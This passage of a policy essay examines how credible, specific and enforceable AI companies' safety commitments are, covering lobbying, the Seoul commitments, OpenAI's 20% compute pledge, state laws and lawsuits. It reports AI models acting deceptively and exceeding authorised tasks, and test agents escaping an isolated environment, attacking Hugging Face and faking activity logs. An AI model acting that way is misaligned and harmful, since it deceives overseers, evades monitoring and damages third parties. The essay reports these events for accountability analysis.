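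The dispute is therefore good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about those two uses, but it shows much less about the company's other promises. During the same standoff, Anthropic loosened its safety framework, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that when Amodei was asked about Claude's possible role in a deadly military strike, he said he did not know how the military had used it. He added that the use did not violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision. Yoder describes a similar difficulty between states, where an observer often can't tell which issue motivated a cooperative act, and so how far the goodwill extends.

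The dispute also reveals little about Anthropic's attitude to oversight, because it concerned what a customer could do with Claude, not what outsiders can examine or stop inside Anthropic.

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no practical way to enforce this and switched both models off worldwide. The company had to obey, so its compliance is weak evidence of sincerity. It also called the order disproportionate and warned that the precedent could halt new releases across the industry. In the same month, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing of models and giving the government power to block unsafe ones. His proposal is compatible with the company's objection because it tied that power to testing.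 Anthropic's response would be better evidence if the government blocked one of its models for failing the kind of test he proposed.

### Models held back from release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and did not reliably stay within the tasks users had authorised.

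OpenAI gave up some revenue and perhaps some of its competitive position, though outsiders can't tell how much. It also had ordinary business reasons to wait. Customers don't want software that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over deaths allegedly linked to its chatbot. A company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision.

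The decision shows caution, whatever the motive. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what to do about the results. The decision would have been evidence about oversight if an outside evaluator had found the problem and OpenAI had accepted a recommendation to delay, or if the company had given someone else the power to stop the release.

Anthropic made a similar choice in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card and gave selected technology partners access to the model so that defenders could prepare before other developers had similar ones. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus more cynically describes a cycle of "scare, hype, release". Anthropic did release a model with more safeguards in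 June, but this fits both Marcus's reading and Anthropic's explanation that defenders needed a head start, so the episode can't settle whether the company was seeking publicity or worried about hackers.

### Lobbying and political money

Companies can tell people who worry about AI that they share the worry while telling investors that they will move fast. The critical essay *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* accuses both Anthropic and OpenAI of courting opposing audiences this way without making concrete commitments. Sending mixed messages about a bill is harder, because the bill has a single text and legislators will ask whether the company supports it.

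Two early examples come from California. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and hire outside auditors. OpenAI opposed it and wrote to its sponsor that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Google and Meta opposed the bill, Elon Musk supported it, and Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower transparency bill that Newsom signed. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI opposed that bill too.

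A company can consistently oppose state rules while wanting national or international ones, especially if fifty states might write fifty different laws. But it should then work for national rules that are at least as strong. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve companies of state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, which would have replaced binding rules with optional ones. Congress soon considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, a form of federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law. Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

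In September 2026, OpenAI moved toward mandatory oversight by supporting the FRONTIER Act. Rubio-Licht reported that this bipartisan House bill would require frontier AI companies to embed outside evaluators in their development processes. But a company gives up little by endorsing a bill before it has a chance of passing. A few days earlier Amodei had promised to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic, so OpenAI was supporting a rule that its closest rival had already volunteered to follow. The endorsement will mean more if OpenAI is still lobbying for the bill when it comes to a vote, and if the final version leaves stronger state rules in place.

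Political donations can be more revealing than endorsements, because they cost money and help elect people who will vote on many bills. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state regulation of AI and launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. He gave as an individual, so his donation is weaker evidence about OpenAI than a company donation would be. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

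A company can still benefit from donating in favour of regulation if the rules hurt its competitors more. The American Conservative, in an article about limits on copying the abilities of other companies' models, accuses Anthropic of wanting to "pull up the ladder behind itself". That criticism is less persuasive for SB 1047 and SB 53, because their main requirements targeted the largest developers, including Anthropic, and not most newcomers.

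A July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that reassuring statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The index was based on the judgement of seven experts. They criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, for reversing its position on Illinois legislation within a month, and for its connection to Leading the Future. They found Google "largely uncooperative on policy" despite Hassabis's public messages. xAI had said little about policy apart from Musk's personal support for SB 1047. The experts credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement.

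The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, so it is not a neutral observer. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before Hassabis published his plan for a standards body and before OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered the institute's survey, but the questions covered whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices. Their answers therefore do not address the criticism of their lobbying.

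The finding about Google shows a general difficulty in judging a company by what one executive says. Hassabis runs one part of a much larger company, and Google's lobbyists may not work for him. He could sincerely want a standards body while Google opposes the law that would create one.

### How the chemical industry came to support inspections

American chemical companies, for example, supported inspection and acted on that support. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, allows international inspectors to visit commercial plants and check that nobody is diverting chemicals to make weapons. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, then the industry's main trade group in the United States, advised the negotiators. Companies opened plants for trial inspections before any treaty required them to. The association later lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention,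 which it did on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Inspectors began visiting commercial plants in the United States in 2000.

The trial inspections took staff time and put trade secrets at some risk. They were partly a reducible cost in Quek's sense, because practice at receiving inspectors would make real inspections easier for a company. Unlike a statement of support, they also gave negotiators practical experience of checking a plant without exposing confidential information.

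The industry had strong commercial reasons to help. By late 1996 enough countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect the following April, whether or not the United States joined. Members would then have to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. The association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. Taking part in the negotiations also let the industry influence the rules on confidentiality, and supporting the treaty helped the public distinguish its ordinary products from poison gas.

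These gains make the industry's support poor evidence that it sincerely cared about chemical weapons. But they made its commitment more credible, because companies that needed the export markets had a continuing reason to accept inspectors. Governments created much of that reason by making it expensive to stay outside the treaty. AI companies don't yet face a similar penalty, because there is no international inspection system for AI. Hassabis's plan would eventually create a domestic penalty by requiring models to pass tests before their developers could deploy them in the US market.

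## Specificity: whether anyone could tell that the promise was broken

A penalty can deter a company from breaking a promise only if people can tell when the promise has been broken. The more specific a promise is, the clearer it is what an outsider would have to see to conclude that the company had broken it. A company that promised "We will work closely with outside experts on safety" could consult one professor once a year and say it had kept its promise, and nobody could prove otherwise.

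Here is an invented promise for comparison: "From 1 March, our company and its subsidiaries will not release any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until an outside evaluator has had the finished model for 20 working days. The evaluator will publish the dates. Our board can change this rule with 90 days' notice, but not for a model already in training."

This promise specifies seven things: whom it binds (the company and its subsidiaries), what they will do (hand over the model and wait), what triggers the duty (finishing a model above that size), by when (before release, from 1 March), by what measure (20 working days), who checks (the evaluator), and how the company may change it (through the board, with notice). If the evaluator received a model on a Monday and the company released it that Friday, the company could hardly deny breaking the promise. The promise is still weak,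 because the company could release the model on the 21st working day whatever the evaluator found.

For AI, the measure is usually the hardest part to specify. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes thresholds based on a model's capabilities, on the likelihood or severity of harm, and on computing power in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). Computing power is the easiest to count but a loose guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less of it. A limit on harm is closest to what the public cares about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. Two honest analysts could estimate that chance very differently for the same model, even though the limit is stated in exact numbers. Most companies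 use capability thresholds, which fall somewhere in between.

### The Seoul commitments, line by line

Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In the preamble, as the UK government published it, the companies undertake to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France". That summit took place in February 2025, so anyone could then check a company's website to see whether it had met the deadline.

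The preamble also lists good practices, such as "to work toward information sharing" and "to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". It gives no amounts, so almost any spending would count as keeping the promise.

Under paragraph I, companies will assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) discusses what companies should disclose at those stages. The numbered paragraphs use "as appropriate" four times and never name anyone other than the company to decide what is appropriate. Companies "should also consider" the results of outside evaluations, but outsiders cannot observe whether a company has considered them.

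Paragraph II requires thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", without specifying who decides this. The law firm Freshfields took it to be the company. Outsiders can check whether a company has published its thresholds, an explanation of how it chose them and some examples, all of which the paragraph requires. But the text gives them no basis for objecting that a threshold is too high.

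In Paragraph III of the Seoul commitments, companies promised to explain how they would identify and carry out safety measures, but they could leave the choice of measures for later. In 2023 the UK government had described a stricter practice, in which companies committed to "specific mitigations at each of those thresholds".

Paragraph IV contains the most demanding promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. Paragraphs V and VI require companies to "continually invest" in these measures and to assign "sufficient resources", again without figures. Under paragraph VII, companies will be open with the public except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Outsiders would need to see the withheld information to judge whether a company had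 applied this exception fairly.

Paragraph VIII is the closest to a promise of oversight. In it, companies promise to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and others take part in assessing their models and checking whether they follow their own frameworks. An outsider could easily spot a breach, but a company has to do almost nothing to keep the promise, since one that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

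The table compares the duty to publish a framework with the promise to stop.

| Part of the promise | Publish a safety framework | Do not develop or deploy if the risks stay too high |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | 16 named organisations | The same 16 |
| What they will do | Publish a document | Hold back a model |
| What triggers it | Nothing further | The company's finding that safeguards cannot keep the risk below its threshold |
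| By when | The summit in France | No date |
| By what measure | Whether a framework on severe risks exists | A threshold that the company sets |
| Who checks | Anyone | Nobody outside the company |
| How it may change | Companies may revise their approach if they publish their reasons | The same, and this includes the threshold |

A company would knowingly break the promise in the right-hand column only if it decided that its model had crossed the company's own threshold, decided that no safeguard would help, and went ahead anyway. Outsiders could find out, for instance if an employee leaked the internal assessment, so the promise has some content. But it offers little protection against a company that deceives itself on either point, because the duty applies only after the company has reached both conclusions.

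Whether anyone could tell that a company had broken its promise therefore depends largely on the thresholds it went on to write. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies defined most capability thresholds with terms such as "meaningful uplift" (help to someone planning an attack), without specifying how much help would count as meaningful.

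A few companies set more exact thresholds. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is an improvement like the one from its o1 model to its o3 model, made in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. xAI set its limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack.

Companies can also make a commitment less precise when they revise it. Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. Stelling and colleagues found that the next version dropped the figure and the dates and referred only to a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". If AI doubled the pace of research, someone with the data could argue under the old wording that the model had reached the threshold, but under the new wording the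 company could reply that doubling was not substantial. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments, so it could leave out those actions without breaking a promise. The study covers only documents, so a company may be more careful in practice than its framework suggests, but outsiders can't count on that.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work on aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems that are much smarter than humans to do what humans intend. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote in the post that OpenAI would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. Compute is computing power, which AI companies get mostly from specialised chips.

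OpenAI's promise specified a share (a fifth), a base (the computing power it had secured by July 2023), an end date (July 2027) and a purpose. The post described the team's work as additional to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer, which suggests that computing power used for those efforts would not count. But the post gave no figure for the base, no schedule, and no way for outsiders to check.

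*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to a source familiar with the team, OpenAI never explained how to calculate the amount. The source listed three possible readings. In the table, 100 units stand for a full year's use of all the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The split in the last row is one example of a schedule that leaves most of the work to the end.

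| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% in each of four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

Under the first reading, the team would receive four times as much in total as under either of the others. If it received 2 units in its first year, it would be 18 short under the first reading, 3 short under the second and on schedule under the third.

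People also lost track of what the 20% was a percentage of. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and reported that OpenAI would dedicate 20% of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years". Even Leike, in a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), wrote only that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The difference is large for a fast-growing company. If OpenAI's computing power increased tenfold by 2027, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the total.

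In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20%. Managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between the company's quarterly reviews of computing budgets. Most of the sources said the problem worsened after Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, though one said it had existed from the start. They spoke anonymously, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

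The New Yorker later reported, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, that four people who worked on or closely with the team estimated its share at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of it came from the oldest chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it was reserving better hardware for profitable work. The estimate is also a share of OpenAI's total compute at the time, while the promise was a share of what it had in July 2023. If the total had doubled since then, 2% of the new total would be 4% of the old one.

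Five senators asked in a letter (US Senate, 2024) whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to "dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". This wording covered all safety research, so OpenAI could more easily claim to have kept this promise than the original one. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. His letter added that the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company, and Altman posted much the same on 1 August.

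OpenAI was partly right. The 2023 post said "we expect many teams to contribute", so it did not promise the whole amount to one team. But the purpose in 2023 was to align superintelligence. Once every kind of safety work counts, OpenAI can include work on existing products, which the post had treated as separate.

Nobody can yet show that OpenAI broke the promise as written, because it has until July 2027 to use the compute. If the reports are accurate, though, its managers were not treating the 20% as a budget. They turned down requests for compute from the team the company had called its main research bet, even though that team had received far less than it would have if the compute were spread evenly over the period.

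If OpenAI had promised "substantial resources" instead of a specific number, the researchers could still have complained, but they could not have measured a shortfall, and the senators would have had no figure to ask about. OpenAI could have settled most of the argument by publishing each year how much compute went to this research, as a share of the July 2023 amount.

OpenAI used the same percentage again in August 2026, when it said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That figure covers the computing used to monitor models at work and is measured against a different base, so it can't show whether OpenAI kept its promise about research.

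### Who can bind the company

Murati's reported remark raises the question of who at OpenAI had agreed to the 20%. Two legal scholars at Harvard asked some of the largest companies in America a similar question. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by their association, the Business Roundtable, committing to run their companies for the benefit of all stakeholders, including workers, communities and shareholders. Newspapers treated it as a historic change. Luca Enriques, a law professor at Oxford, thought the commitment was "too generic to actually benefit stakeholders" (quoted in Fortune, 2021).

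In *Was the Business Roundtable Statement on Corporate Purpose Mostly for Show?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) tested whether chief executives expected the statement to change their companies much, without waiting to see what the companies did. Boards normally vote on major decisions, such as a large acquisition or a change of strategy, so chief executives who expected much change should have asked their boards to approve the statement. They wrote to 173 of the companies and asked for the most senior person or body that had approved the decision to join. Of the 48 that answered, 47 named the chief executive and one named the board.

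They considered other explanations. A domineering chief executive might have ignored the board, but they thought such a person would more likely have pressed it to agree. The signatures might have expressed personal beliefs, but the statement was about how the signatories would lead their companies. They concluded that the chief executives had not expected to change much. Two companies told them that the statement described the companies' existing practices.

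More than two-thirds of the companies gave no usable answer. Bebchuk and Tallarita saw no reason to think that these companies were more likely than the rest to have consulted their boards, and a company whose board had voted would probably have mentioned it. Their later study, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), looked for signs that companies had followed through. In a commentary quoted by Board Agenda (2021), they wrote that the statement "did not represent a meaningful commitment".

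A journalist could ask every company that joined the Seoul commitments or signed the 2026 White House accord who agreed on its behalf. The Seoul text lists organisations but not those people. An answer of "the chief executive" would suggest that the company did not expect the promise to change its plans much, and that a successor might feel free to drop it. It would not prove bad faith, especially at a company whose founder is firmly in charge.

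Executives' own writings may not commit their companies. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for the industry to slow down (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). A chief scientist can greatly influence research without having the authority to commit the company to a slower pace. Even a chief executive may be writing only for himself, as Altman was in "The Gentle Singularity", an essay on his personal blog. In his September essay, by contrast, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic itself was committing to admit evaluators, and the company's own announcement in October confirmed that he had spoken for it.

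A promise on a company's website is harder to disown, but keeping it may still depend on the people who wrote it. OpenAI published the 20% promise under its own name, but Kahn's sources said that when Sutskever left, the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its computing power. In the post, OpenAI mentioned neither a board decision nor an executive responsible for delivering the chips.

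Outsiders can rely more on a policy that the board has adopted. Anthropic's board approves the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and must consult an outside trust about changes. OpenAI's safety framework allows the board to reverse management's decisions. Such a policy stays in force when a chief executive leaves, but the board can still rewrite it. The third version of Anthropic's policy, in 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short.

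### Promises that go out of date

Companies can reasonably object to precise promises because they wrote the first safety frameworks before they knew which dangers would matter most or how to measure them. A company that must keep to an outdated test may spend its effort on the wrong danger. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a framework meant mainly to help a company learn, although it makes the framework less useful for holding the company to account. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that developers may update their policies as they learn more about the risks.

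A company can also keep to the wording of a precise promise but defeat its purpose. In October 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general about its restructuring, which left a nonprofit foundation in control of the business. The agreement gave the foundation a year to add a director who did not also sit on the board of the business. About six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent", because only two of the foundation's 11 directors were now not also on the board of the business.

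That criticism is fair, but it is mostly about how little the agreement required. OpenAI appointed the director on time. If the agreement had required only "appropriate independence", OpenAI might have appointed nobody and claimed that the existing board was independent enough.

Companies can partly solve the problem of outdated promises by fixing in advance how they may revise them. The companies that joined the Seoul commitments did this to some extent, keeping the right to change their approach but agreeing to publish their reasons when they did. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has given reasons by comparing the old and new versions and looking for an explanation. Anthropic published extensive reasons when it dropped its promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for some of the weaker wording in Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks, although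 both Google and xAI had joined the Seoul commitments.

A duty to give reasons lets outsiders see what has changed and dispute the explanation, but it will not stop a company from weakening a promise, as Anthropic's revision shows. The timing of a change can matter as much as the reasons, because a company is most tempted to relax a rule when a finished model is about to fail it. A company could guard against this by promising to hold each model to the rules in force when its training began.

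## Enforceability: what happens to a company that breaks its promise

A company can make a precise promise in good faith and still want to break it later. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) explains why with the example of a government that wants no houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams there. If people believed the announcement, nobody would move in and the government would never need the dams. But once a town stands on the plain, the government would rather build dams than let it flood. People foresee this, so they ignore the announcement and build houses. Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that was best beforehand is no longer best afterwards, even though nobody lied and nothing unexpected happened.

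A promise to hold back an unsafe model can fail in the same way. The company usually makes it long before the model exists, when the promise costs nothing and reassures recruits and regulators. By the time the model is ready, the company has had most of that benefit, and each day of waiting costs money. Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change, for example by delaying new ones for two years. An AI company that can rewrite its safety framework at the next board meeting has no such protection against changing its mind later.

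Another remedy is to give someone else the power to enforce the promise. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how the English crown, which had often repaid its lenders late or not at all, became able to borrow far more. After the revolution of 1688, the king depended for money on Parliament, which represented many of his lenders. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, because lenders trusted a king who could no longer default at will. Sussman and Yafeh (2006) later found that interest rates stayed high for decades, so lenders may have come to trust the new institutions more slowly than North and Weingast thought. The case still shows why a company might want others to have the power to punish it.

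### How large a penalty has to be

The prospect of a penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

size of the penalty × chance of paying it > gain from breaking the promise

A company that breaks its promise faces a penalty only if someone notices the breach, someone with authority acts on it, and the case succeeds. If outsiders notice 80% of breaches, and the authorities pursue half of those and win half of their cases, the chance of a penalty is 20%.

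Suppose an AI company's safety framework promises 30 days of outside testing before each release, and the company would make an extra $100 million in profit by skipping the tests. California's SB 53, the 2025 transparency law, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. If the company has a 20% chance of paying that maximum, its expected penalty is $200,000, or 0.2% of the gain. Even if it were certain to pay, it would still gain $99 million.

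Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The table applies these penalties and those in two other laws to the same company, assuming it spent $1 billion on computing power for the model and has annual revenue of $20 billion.

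| Law | Maximum penalty in the example | Chance of paying needed to deter the breach |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as enacted | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| SB 53, before the cut | $10 million | No chance is high enough |
| SB 1047, first violation (vetoed) | $100 million | At 100% the company only breaks even |
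| SB 1047, later violation (vetoed) | $300 million | More than 33% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue | $600 million | More than 17% |

A prosecutor might count several violations in one release, but it would take more than 100 maximum penalties under SB 53 to cancel the gain. A lawsuit can also harm a company beyond the fine, such as by making embarrassing documents public. The gain from a breach is often much smaller. If publishing a risk summary costs a company $100,000 in staff time, an expected penalty of $200,000 is enough to make it publish. SB 53 is therefore better suited to making companies disclose information than to making them delay a release.

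### State laws on published frameworks

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires each of these companies to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The company decides most of what its framework promises, but breaking the published framework is illegal. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

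Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties. He doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. The good-faith exception covers statements but not a failure to follow the framework. The law also protects employees who assess the most serious risks from retaliation if they report violations to him, which makes him more likely to hear of a breach.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had classed as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for such models, and the group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". Fortune reported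 that OpenAI considered the safeguards necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with an ability to act autonomously over long periods.

That complaint has no known public outcome. To win such a case, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the Midas Project's reading was right, so the loose drafting helps OpenAI. In September the group also alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This second complaint has no known outcome either.

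In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers OpenAI's restructuring a loss for the public, compared it with the company's Preparedness Framework and found it weaker. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, whereas under the new framework OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The new framework also largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the Preparedness Framework covers.

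A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains in effect, but the company can now argue that SB 53 applies only to a narrower document. Legislators could avoid this by setting the minimum contents of the promise themselves, as SB 1047 did by requiring outside audits.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the incident fell outside SB 53. The law requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", but most of its definitions require death, injury or damage on a very large scale. The one exception covers a model that deceives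 its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer might try to argue that the incident meets this definition, since the agents faked parts of their activity logs. Scott Wiener, who sponsored both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans. The state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the law has no enforcement record because it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a law on similar subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced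 further steps towards mandatory safety standards in November.

### The European code of practice

Companies choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, but the law it accompanies is compulsory. By signing, developers of the most capable models agree to keep a safety framework, report serious incidents and, with some exceptions, use outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

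The duties underlying the code come from the EU's AI Act, so they apply to a company whether or not it signs. Signing gives the company an accepted way to show that it complies. The Commission therefore can't fine a company merely for departing from the code. It has to show that the company broke the Act, intentionally or through negligence, and the company may argue that it met its duties by other means.

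The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Among the penalties in the table that are in force, only this one could exceed the profit from an early release. But the Commission has been able to impose it only since August 2026, so companies have little enforcement history for estimating the chance of a fine. The Commission may also hesitate to punish an American company heavily if it expects the US government to retaliate.

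### False statements to the public

A company can face legal action over a misleading promise even if no law required it to make one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Most states have similar laws.

These laws work best against false claims about the present. If a company states that it monitors all its tests, investigators can compare the claim with its records. If the company promises to monitor all future tests and stops a year later, it can reply that it intended to keep the promise when it made it. Under the traditional law of fraud, a broken promise counts as a false statement only if the speaker never intended to keep it, which is hard to prove.

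On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators detailed information. The title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

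The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which could become a large sum if a court counted every misled customer separately. Bonta has also asked for an injunction, a court order that could restrict how OpenAI tests its models. That might cost the company more than a fine, since it could delay products. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that the company took the problem seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's allegations.

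Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT, Fortune reported. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, personally liable. If that succeeds, it could change executives' behaviour more than a fine on the company would, because the person who decides on a release would bear some of the cost.

The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook, for example, agreed to an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The penalty was large, but it came seven years after the order, which is a long time in AI.

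Private lawsuits can fail for reasons unrelated to whether a company kept its word. Elon Musk claimed that OpenAI took his money and then abandoned its nonprofit mission. In May 2026 a jury decided that he had waited too long to sue, according to ArcaMax. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him.

### False statements to investors

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so investors can now sue over its safety statements. People who bought shares in the offering can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement, the document that describes the company to buyers, contained a materially false or misleading claim. They don't have to prove that Anthropic intended to deceive them. For statements elsewhere, such as in a later essay by its chief executive, investors generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was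 reckless about whether it was true.

In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", which is largely a judgement about the future. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that investors can sue over an opinion in a registration statement if the company didn't sincerely hold it, or if the company misled them by leaving out facts about the basis for it. Making the statement in the filing therefore exposes Anthropic to some legal risk, so investors don't have to rely only on its word.

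Companies usually argue that the claim was "puffery", a boast too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) an appeals court dismissed a case over a health insurer's general statements about integrity and compliance because it considered them a clear example of puffery. A court would probably treat a statement such as "we take safety extremely seriously" the same way.

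Specific claims carry more legal risk than vague ones. In 2010 an explosion at a West Virginia mine owned by Massey Energy killed 29 people. Massey had told investors that safety came first and had published accident rates that compared well with its industry's. In 2012 a judge refused to dismiss the investors' suit, and Massey's new owner later agreed to pay $265 million to settle it. The risk of such suits gives a listed AI company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague language, so the law against false promises may also make promises less specific.

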